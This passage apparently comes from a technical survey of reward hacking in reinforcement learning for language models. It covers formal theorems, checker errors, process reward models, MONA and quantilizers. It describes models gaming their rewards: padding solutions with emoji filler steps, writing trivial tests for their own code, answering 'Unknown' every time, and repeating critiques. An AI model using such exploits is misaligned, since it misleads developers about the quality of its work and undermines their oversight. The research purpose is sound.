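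The theorem assumes a finite environment and rewards that depend on states and actions, but its main limitation is its strict definition of hackability. A pair of rewards is hackable if they conflict over any two policies, even ones that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They point out that a dishwashing agent could in principle solve climate change and earn a low dishwashing reward, which is no reason to distrust the reward.

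*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a developer would worry about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Reward hacking then means that the best policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

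In the three-procedure example with fixed success rates, the policy that maximizes the reward always recalls. If recalled answers are worth 0.2, this policy's value is 0.18, below the original policy's 0.276, so it counts as reward hacking. If they are worth 0.4, its value is 0.36, above the original policy's 0.312, so it does not count as reward hacking. The reward is hackable in both cases under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

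### Competition for limited resources

Other formal results explain why optimizing an incomplete reward might reduce whatever it leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by $L$ attributes that a person cares about, and give the machine a reward that increases with only some of them. A resource constraint prevents all the attributes from increasing at once.

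If the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the reward omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The person cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the reward counts only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Suppose the two counted attributes start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, the attributes within each pair stay equal, and none can fall below zero.

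| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest reward | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Value rises at first because the counted attributes start out scarce, then falls below its starting point. The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. The main theorem shows that when an omitted attribute can fall very far, optimizing any incomplete reward eventually pushes value below any chosen level, provided that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to meet this condition because gains in the counted attributes become less and less worthwhile.

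For a language model, omitted attributes might include readable reasoning or care with a user's files, and the limited resource might be tokens or tool calls. The theorem applies only if these attributes compete with success for that resource. If an outcome-only reward has no length limit or penalty for extra steps, a model may be able to take care without lowering its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a suitable incomplete reward is safe if the machine keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, which gives some theoretical support for penalties on side effects.

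Economists studied a similar problem in employment contracts. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this to AI. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort $B$ among $N$ qualities, of which the evaluation covers only $K$. It acts as if it maximized

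$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{w}_i\, g_i(e_i), \qquad \tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $e_i$ is effort, $g_i$ converts it into quality with diminishing returns, $w_i$ is the developer's true weight and $r_i$ is the weight in the evaluation. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's aims, drives the agent's behavior.

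Their main proposition is that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into uncovered qualities, and puts in less whenever both the ideal and actual allocations give some effort to every quality. In that case, the developer also gets less than the best possible result. In the proof, uncovered qualities have the lowest ratio of effective to true weight, $1-\lambda$. If the agent put more than the ideal effort into them, it would have to do the same for every other quality, and the total would exceed the budget.

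In a simple example, two qualities are equally important, but only one is covered. Let $g(e) = \sqrt{e}$, with a budget of 1 and all true and evaluation weights equal to 1. An even split of effort is ideal and is worth 1.41. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the covered quality, and the result is worth 1.34. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it puts in 99%, and the result is worth 1.09.

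Wang and Huang present their axioms as undeniable and conclude that reward hacking is inevitable. The axioms about finite evaluation and finite resources are hard to dispute, but the proof also assumes that effort on one quality does nothing for another. If a model needs sound reasoning to get the right answer, rewarding the answer also rewards effort on the reasoning. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the distortion but argue that some remains unless the correlation is perfect. Under their proposition, the loss can also be zero if the ideal allocation already puts no effort into the qualities that the evaluation doesn't cover.

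The proposition is also limited because it uses an ideal allocation of effort as its comparison. A model could improve in every respect during training and still fall short of what the same effort might have achieved. The proposition therefore predicts neglect of unmeasured qualities, but not the fall in value that defines a proxy failure.

Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair of tools creates one new quality to check, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. But this counts every interaction equally, and most pairs of tools may matter little to the result. The argument also relies on the loss growing with the uncovered share, which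 the main proposition doesn't establish.

### Why value can fall late in training

Proxy failures often appear only after a period of real improvement. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. As in Skalse and colleagues' proof, each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid shape with flat faces, and reward and value each increase in one fixed direction.

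Training starts inside the shape and moves in the direction that raises reward fastest. If the directions of reward and value are less than 90° apart, value rises too. When training reaches a face, it can't go further in that direction, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises reward. This may lower value, and so may each later change of direction.

For example, suppose a policy has two adjustable quantities, with $x$ at most 1 and $y$ at most 3. Reward is $x + y$ and value is $x - 0.2y$. Both quantities start at zero, and training raises them equally until $x$ reaches its limit.

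| Point | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $x=0,\; y=0$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x=1,\; y=1$ | 2 | 0.8 |
| $x=1,\; y=3$ | 4 | 0.4 |

While $x$ can still grow, its benefit hides the harm from $y$. Once the model has made all the improvements that raise both reward and value, it can only raise reward further in ways that lower value.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small artificial environments such as grids and random networks of states. They created proxies by mixing a random true reward with another random reward in varying proportions. Value rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The effect is therefore common in these environments, but the percentage depends on how they generated the rewards and can't be used to estimate the rate in language models.

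Their remedy is to stop training early. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between reward and value is at most $\theta$. Training should stop when the next step would satisfy

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\text{distance between the two policies' points}} < \|R\| \sin\theta,$$

where $\|R\|$ is the length of the reward's direction vector, counting only directions in which policies can move. The left side is the reward gained per unit of movement. When it is high, every value function within the permitted angle must also be rising. When it drops below the threshold, at least one of them would fall.

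In the example, the angle is 56.3° and the threshold is 1.18. The first stretch gains 1.41 units of reward per unit of distance, so training continues. The second gains only 1, so training stops at a value of 0.8, before the decline.

The rule prevented a fall in value in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any permitted value function would fall, even if the real one would keep rising. If the assumed angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. To apply the rule to an outcome-only reward, a developer would need a limit on how much the ignored paths matter, which is often uncertain.

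### When the checker accepts wrong code

Checker errors are a different problem, because even a developer who cares only about the output gets something worse than the reward indicates. They are also common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Zhang then tested whether training increasingly exploits such errors, as the results above might suggest, in an experiment whose main predictions and analyses were preregistered.

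Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. The reward used either the original tests, about three per problem, or a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang ran each version with five random seeds and kept everything else the same.

During training, the model with the weaker tests received 8.4 percentage points more reward. On new problems, graded with the larger test sets, the two models' scores differed by only 0.2 points. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75, within the margin of 1.5 that Zhang had set beforehand. Both models did better than the original.

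The share of rewarded solutions that failed the larger test set also stayed flat, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Some of these solutions failed because of faults in the larger test sets, not because the code was wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 solutions that failed and classified 48% as wrong code. The weaker tests therefore rewarded real bugs throughout training, but the model didn't produce them more often as training went on.

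The model already made most of the errors before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the original model and recorded how often the weaker tests accepted code that the larger set rejected. This rate predicted well which problems would produce rewarded errors during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the same wrong output made up at least as large a share of accepted errors in untrained models as in trained ones.

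The arithmetic of selection helps explain why the overall share of errors didn't measurably grow. If a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, one round of selection multiplies the odds of a right answer by about six. But a wrong program that passes a test suite passes it every time, just as a right one does. When both appear in a group, they get the same advantage, so the reward favors neither. In about 12% of groups with any accepted solution, every accepted solution failed the larger test set, so those groups did push toward errors.

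Two other small models gave similar results, though the share of rewarded errors declined slightly in one. Zhang then trained both for 800 steps instead of 400 and again found no growth in that share, although the test could easily have missed a modest increase in one of the two. The problems were short and the models small, so results might differ with longer tasks or more capable models.

The experiment is good evidence that training doesn't exploit every gap in a reward, but it doesn't show that checker errors are harmless. Zhang describes arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which deliberately introduced, systematic checker errors caused training to stall or collapse. The damage depended on the pattern of the errors rather than their overall rate.

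The amount of reward available through a gap also matters. Shen's agents received extra reward for breaking the limit and learned to break it more often, but in Zhang's experiment a wrong program that passed the tests received the same reward as a right one.

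## Ways to constrain the path, and what they cost

A developer who cares how a model reaches a result can reward the method as well as the result. In mathematics, the developer can grade whole solutions against a marking scheme or reward causally important reasoning, and for actions, penalize side effects. The oldest approach for language models is feedback on each step of a written solution.

### Feedback on each step

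In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. In the outcome-based version, the model saw five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and trained on those with the right final answer. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate solutions written by people.

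At test time, each system again generated 96 solutions and chose one, either by majority vote or with a reward model. An *outcome reward model* predicts whether a solution will end in the right answer. A *process reward model* predicts whether the steps so far are correct, and this one was trained on 1,560 solutions in which human annotators had marked the first major mistake. Annotators then checked the reasoning behind 200 right answers from each system.

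| Training | How the system chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of people | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then right answers only | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
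| Imitation, then the outcome reward model's score | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The two kinds of supervision led to similar accuracy but very different reasoning, as under-specification would suggest. The best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of the problems it answered correctly, compared with 14.0% for PaLM-540B, an earlier and larger model.

That system used no step labels. Its reward model had learned only from final answers, yet Uesato and colleagues found that such models agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the final-answer labels they had trained on. They warn that this may be peculiar to GSM8K. The system's other source of information about method was the human solutions it had imitated first. Imitation seems to have mattered a great deal. Among systems that trained on right answers and used an outcome reward model to choose solutions, the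 error rate was 12.4% without prior imitation and 3.7% with it. Each system had its own reward model, trained on its own solutions, so imitation may not explain the whole difference. (The differences among the best systems are too small to interpret, because the annotators often disagreed.)

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, then tried step labels on harder problems, using 800,000 human ratings of individual steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. The researchers used the ratings only up to the first mistake, so step labels add information beyond a verdict on the whole solution only when the solution is incorrect, by showing where that mistake is. The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities it gives for each step being correct, so a solution with twenty steps at 98% each scores 67%.

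Lightman and colleagues used reward models only to choose among solutions a model had already written, not to train that model by reinforcement learning. The solutions chosen by their best process reward model had the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. Its lead over the outcome reward model grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen in training, the process reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model scored 63.8%.

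This comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. For a cleaner test, Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model in place of human labelers and trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label: a rating of every step, the large model's verdict on the whole solution, or only whether the final answer was right. When the small models had to choose the best of 500 solutions, those trained on step ratings did best at every amount of training data. Those trained on whole-solution verdicts came second.

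The final-answer check is the better baseline for judging outcome-only rewards, because RLVR normally uses it. Lightman and colleagues consider the whole-solution verdict more relevant, because they think MATH overstates the problem of right answers with wrong reasoning. The gap between the two baselines suggests that correct answers with unsound reasoning make final-answer labels less useful. The experiment graded every chosen solution by its answer, so it shows that step labels help find right answers but doesn't show that the chosen solutions were sounder.

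### Training against the step score

Reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on a reward model than choosing among 500 finished solutions does, because the solver can learn to write whatever scores well. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics with a reward for the right answer, and then added a process reward model's scores to that reward.

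| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% |
| Right answers only | 30.58% |
| Right answers plus step scores | 11.16% |
| Right answers plus corrected step scores | 31.44% |

The model trained on uncorrected step scores had learned to pad its solutions. In one example it wrote five sensible steps and then a long series of filler steps, each containing only a single word or an emoji. The process reward model gave the filler steps low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20 in the example, but the reward was the sum of all the scores, so each filler step increased it. In the main experiments a right answer was worth 5 points, so 39 filler steps at 0.13 each would add more than a right answer.

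Gao and colleagues corrected the scores in two ways. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a good step scoring 0.97 earns nothing and a filler step scoring 0.13 loses 0.77, so padding no longer pays. *Delta* replaces each step's score $r_k$ with the difference between it and the next score. The last step is left to the reward for the right answer, so the step before it keeps its full score. For a solution with $K$ steps, nearly everything cancels:

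$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-2} (r_k - r_{k+1}) + r_{K-1} = r_1.$$

Extra steps therefore can't raise the total. The later scores still affect training, because Gao and colleagues used PPO, which credits each step with the rewards from that step onward. For step $k$, those rewards add up to the step's own score, $r_k$, plus the reward for a right answer. GRPO usually gives one advantage to the whole response, so with Delta the only step score that would count is the first.

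The step scores made training more fragile. The corrections prevented the collapse, but accuracy was less than one percentage point higher than with rewarding right answers alone.

Wang and colleagues met the same problem when they trained judging models with a reward for critiques that resembled human ones. At first they measured how many of the human critic's points the model covered, and the model learned to write far too many points. A measure that also penalized irrelevant points worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell, which is a proxy failure in the process reward. They then had the program that compared critiques check for repetition first.

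In one experiment, step rewards raised accuracy but apparently did not improve the reasoning. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing many more steps than the reference. Accuracy reached 63.7% with this reward, compared with 53.8% with a reward on the final answer. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the process-trained model's solutions had valid reasoning, compared with 40% of the outcome-trained model's, and their lengths were further from those of the reference solutions. The validity figures come from the paper's table and contradict its abstract, which reports that the process reward made the reasoning more valid.

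These figures are hard to interpret. The process-trained model also had a smaller share of steps matching the reference on those 45 questions, even though its reward measured that match. Giving the final answer 10% of the weight raised the share of valid solutions to 60%, a suspiciously large effect for such a small change. The accuracy result is more reliable because it rests on 1,319 questions. But the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer, so the "process-only" reward probably rewarded right answers as well.

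*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) found no useful signal from step rewards for any of three small models on two kinds of artificial puzzle, one about prices and one about logic. Half of the puzzles had no solution. The researchers tried dividing the reasoning into steps by sentence, by line or by explicit tags, and scoring the steps with a language model, with rules that checked intermediate values, or with a measure of the model's uncertainty. Where a plausible step reward existed, it was specific to one kind of puzzle.

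The outcome reward failed on the price puzzles too. All three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for half of the puzzles. Liu and colleagues had more success with ANCHOR, a method that adds one correct worked solution to each group of responses as if the model had written it. If the model's own five responses are all wrong, it learns nothing from the group under ordinary GRPO. With the worked solution included, that solution has an advantage of about +2.24 and each wrong response has one of about −0.45, so training moves the model toward the method in the worked solution. Accuracy on the price puzzles rose from 50% to 99% for the strongest model, and to 66% and 61% for the other two. ANCHOR requires a full solution to every training problem. Liu and colleagues could generate these automatically because they had built the puzzles, but most developers would have to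 write or buy them.

### What a step label measures

Human step labels are expensive, so most recent work labels steps by other means. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes many automatic and partly automatic methods. Formal tools such as theorem provers can label steps accurately if someone can translate the reasoning into a formal language the tool can check. Other methods run code, search through possible continuations or infer step scores from final answers alone.

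Gao and colleagues used a common method based on continuations. They had a model finish each partial solution eight times and labeled the latest step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. This method can label a bad step correct. Suppose a step contains an error, but the model still reaches the right answer 20% of the time, by correcting the error or producing a memorized answer. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. The label measures whether the model can still reach the right answer after the step, not whether the step is valid. A process reward model trained on such labels therefore scores individual steps by a standard that is still based on the outcome.

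This distinction also helps interpret a theoretical result that seems to make step labels unnecessary. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. The proof assumes good *coverage*, meaning roughly that the training data includes enough of the situations and actions that matter to the policy the developer wants.

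Total rewards can reveal the value of individual steps. Suppose a run's total reward is the sum of its step rewards, and the developer sees only the totals. If runs with steps A and B earn 1, runs with B and C earn 1, and runs with A and C earn 2, then A and C must each be worth 1 and B must be worth 0. With enough varied runs, the developer can recover the step rewards without step labels.

The theorem therefore concerns how much data a learner needs to find a good policy for a *given* reward, not which of two equally rewarded paths a developer would prefer. If deriving an answer and recalling it both earn 1, more data won't favor either one, so the developer has to supply a preference that isn't in the outcome. The polynomial factor in the theorem can also be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a task with 100 steps could require 10,000 times as much data.

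The same paper proves that any policy's *advantage function* can serve as an optimal process reward model. The advantage of a step is the expected reward after taking it, minus the policy's average expected reward at that point. In the earlier example of three procedures, the model succeeds 45% of the time overall. Choosing recall, which succeeds 90% of the time, has an advantage of +0.45, while enumeration has +0.15 and derivation −0.15. Rewarding these choices by their advantages would speed up learning, including the shift toward recall, because the model would get credit as soon as it chose a procedure. A developer who wants derivation needs step scores based on another standard, such as a person's judgment of whether the argument holds.

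### DeepSeek's two decisions

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, DeepSeek objects to learned judges of reasoning in general, because policies exploit them and retraining them is expensive. Liu and colleagues' failures fit the first two reasons, and Gao and colleagues' emoji fit the third. DeepSeek adds that its own failures don't show that the approach can't work.

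For requests outside mathematics and code, DeepSeek used a learned reward for helpfulness that scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. Such a reward can still be a poor proxy, since this one rose during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards like it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

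In November 2025, DeepSeek published a model trained with a reward for complete proofs. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, and a right number wouldn't guarantee sound reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier, which is a language model trained to find faults in proofs, and a second model trained to write proofs that the verifier rates highly. Training also encourages the second model to find and fix faults in its own proof before submitting it.

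Grading the proof as a whole avoids having to define a step, but judging correctness is still difficult because a verifier can report faults that don't exist. DeepSeek added *meta-verification*, a check on whether the reported faults are real, and found that it greatly reduced invented ones. As the proof-writing model improved, DeepSeek used more computing power for verification to label the harder proofs automatically, then used those labels to improve the verifier. *DeepSeek-R1* had counted this retraining as a drawback.

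The change depends partly on where we draw the line between the path and the output. When the task is to write a proof, the argument is the output, so a reward for the proof can still be outcome-only. It leaves open how the model found the argument, including any false starts, guesses and searches. That division is right for someone who wants a valid proof, but it wouldn't help a developer whose agent might damage something while looking for one.

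### Approval before the results are in

Delta prevents a step from getting credit for the scores of later steps, but every step still gets credit for the final success. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit as well. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step $t$ gets credit for every reward that follows. In MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval $a_t$:

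$$G_t^{\text{ordinary}} = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T, \qquad\quad G_t^{\text{MONA}} = r_t + a_t.$$

Training never reinforces an action for what it later led to, which makes the optimization myopic. The overseer still considers whether the action looks like good preparation for later steps, so the approval is non-myopic. An agent can carry out long plans, but only if their steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

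In one test environment, which involves test-driven programming, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, and the reward depends on whether the code passes the model's own tests. Suppose its code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones 95% of the time. Trivial tests then earn 0.35 more reward on average, so ordinary training favors them. With MONA, the test-writing step gets only the overseer's rating, perhaps 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.3 for trivial ones, so training favors thorough tests.

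In the experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that were too easy, so measured reward rose while the code's true quality fell. MONA prevented this without anyone having to detect the trick. The overseer only had to recognize good tests, not work out why bad ones would later raise the reward.

MONA gives up any strategy whose value the overseer can't see beforehand. Suppose an odd-looking first step would raise later success from 60% to 80%, but the overseer rates it 0.5 and the usual step 0.7. With ordinary training, the model would discover the better step by trial and error, but MONA would train it not to take that step. The loss depends on how well the overseer can plan, so it is likely to be largest where the model is better at the task than its overseer.

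MONA's protection depends on the overseer rating each step before seeing how the run turned out. Otherwise, the rating can again give the step credit for later results. MONA also doesn't prevent a trick that fits within one step, such as writing code that detects the particular tests it will face. And a model can learn to exploit the approval score itself, for instance by writing tests that look more thorough than they are.

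### Limits that don't require seeing the path

Step scores and approval both need a judge who can assess the path. A *quantilizer* needs only a ranking of the results and a source of reasonably safe behavior. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. If the agent looks for the most profitable strategy, it might choose one that causes a crash.

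A quantilizer doesn't look for the best strategy. It starts from a *base distribution* $\pi_0$, such as the behavior of competent people or of an existing model, ranks the possible responses by reward and samples at random from the top fraction $q$. Each response in that fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and every other response gets probability zero. (If a tie straddles the cutoff, the tied responses share what is left.) So for every path $z$ and output $y$,

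$$\pi_q(z,y) \le \frac{\pi_0(z,y)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(z,y) \ge 0$ be any harm that a response does, including harm along the path that nobody measures. Multiplying both sides by $c$ and adding up gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_{z,y} \pi_q(z,y)\, c(z,y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_{z,y} \pi_0(z,y)\, c(z,y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]}{q}.$$

Suppose the base policy deletes a user's file in one run out of 10,000, and each deletion costs \$1,000. The expected cost is 10 cents per run. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ samples from the best-scoring 1% of the base policy's runs, so its expected cost is at most \$10 per run, which it reaches only if every run that deletes a file is in that 1%. If deleting files is unrelated to reward, the expected cost stays at 10 cents.

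A KL penalty also keeps a policy near a starting point, but it depends on the average change in log-probability, so it can allow a large change in the probability of a rare action. Raising the probability of a harmful action from one in a million to one in 100 adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence if nothing else changes. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ can't raise that probability above one in 10,000.

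With a pass-or-fail reward, a quantilizer can produce the same mixture as one round of selection. The three-procedure model is right 45% of the time, so a quantilizer with $q = 0.45$ samples from all of its right answers and no wrong ones. Any harm can become at most $1/0.45$, or about 2.2, times as common as it was in the model's original output. A smaller $q$ would weaken this guarantee without improving the success rate, because all right answers get the same reward.

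The same inequality limits how much a quantilizer can improve, since success is also non-negative. A quantilizer selecting from the original model's responses would need a $q$ of 0.20 or lower to match DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, so unmeasured harms could become five times as common. If the base policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ solves it at most once in 10,000.

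The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If a model already breaks a rule in half its runs, the bound with $q = 0.1$ is five violations per run, which is too loose to be useful. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states the original assumption that whatever the reward leaves out can only make things worse. It also explains the intuition for trusting a demonstrator: teachers may forget to penalize some possible failures, but they should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. A language model trained on internet text is less trustworthy than such a teacher.

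The bound doesn't protect good properties that the reward leaves out. Even if half of the base policy's programs have helpful comments, selecting the fastest 1% could leave only programs without them.

The developer also has to decide what counts as one choice. Sampling whole runs from the top half at most doubles any expected harm. An agent that instead makes ten choices in a row and samples each from the top half could make a particular harmful sequence $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely.

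### Requirements that rewards can't express

Some instructions about method can't be expressed as step rewards. A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state and action, not on what the agent did before. In 2021, David Abel and colleagues proved that for some tasks no Markov reward makes all the acceptable policies optimal and every other policy worse. One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions. The agent must take a different action in each state, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which state.

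Suppose an agent has to back up two files on different drives, A and B, so that one broken drive can't destroy both. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for where it puts the first and second file, and write $V(AB)$ for the total when the first goes on A and the second on B. Then

$$V(AB) + V(BA) = r_1(A) + r_2(B) + r_1(B) + r_2(A) = V(AA) + V(BB).$$

If the two acceptable plans both earn the highest total $M$, the left-hand side equals $2M$, so the right-hand side must too. Neither plan on the right can earn more than $M$, so both must earn exactly $M$. Any step reward that makes both acceptable plans optimal therefore also makes it optimal to put both files on the same drive.

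The difficulty in this example comes from the information used to compute the reward. A reward based on the final state of both drives would solve it, and so would a step reward whose state recorded where the first file went. The theorem gives a reason to be careful about scoring steps in isolation, and an outcome reward can sometimes do better.

Other requirements limit how often a policy does something, and a reward can't fully express these even if it depends on the whole path. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time with a permitted method and 95% of the time with a prohibited one, and the developer will tolerate the prohibited method in at most 1% of runs. The best policy always uses the prohibited method if the penalty for it is below 0.15, and never uses it if the penalty is above 0.15. At exactly 0.15, every mixture of the two methods has the same expected reward. Because expected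 reward is linear in how often the policy uses the prohibited method, no penalty makes 1% better than every other rate.

A *constraint* states the limit directly:

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le d,$$

where $C$ is 1 if a run breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the permitted rate. Here the best policy uses the prohibited method in exactly 1% of runs and succeeds 80.15% of the time. A common way to train such a policy is to raise the penalty while the violation rate is above the limit and lower it while the rate is below. The developer then has to choose an acceptable rate but not guess what penalty will produce it.

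This constraint lowers success by almost 15 points, which is the full advantage of the prohibited method. It also works only if the developer can detect violations, because undetected ones count as compliance. Removing a tool or permission, as Shin did with the batch tool, makes detection unnecessary but also prevents legitimate uses.

### The case for leaving the path free

All these methods rely on somebody's idea of a good path, and that idea may be wrong. DeepSeek left R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained for this reason. During training, words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and increased sharply after step 8,000. A step reward based on short textbook solutions might well have discouraged such reflection, since textbooks seldom include a mistake and its correction.

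DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 offer a rough comparison. R1-Zero's reward constrained only the format of its reasoning. R1 first learned from thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and was also rewarded for keeping to one language.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
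| AIME 2024 (American mathematics competition) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions about format) | 46.6% | 83.3% |

R1-Zero did better on two difficult tests, as one would expect if requiring readable reasoning hurt performance. But R1 did slightly better on AIME and much better on programming and following instructions. R1 also had further training on general tasks and about 800,000 additional examples, so we can't tell from the table how much the constraints themselves helped or hurt.

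The slight loss of performance from the language reward is better evidence, because DeepSeek measured it separately, by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward. Only the coding score fell, while mathematics scores stayed about the same. But a reward for consistent language still lets the model choose its argument, so a reward that prescribed the argument could lower performance much more.
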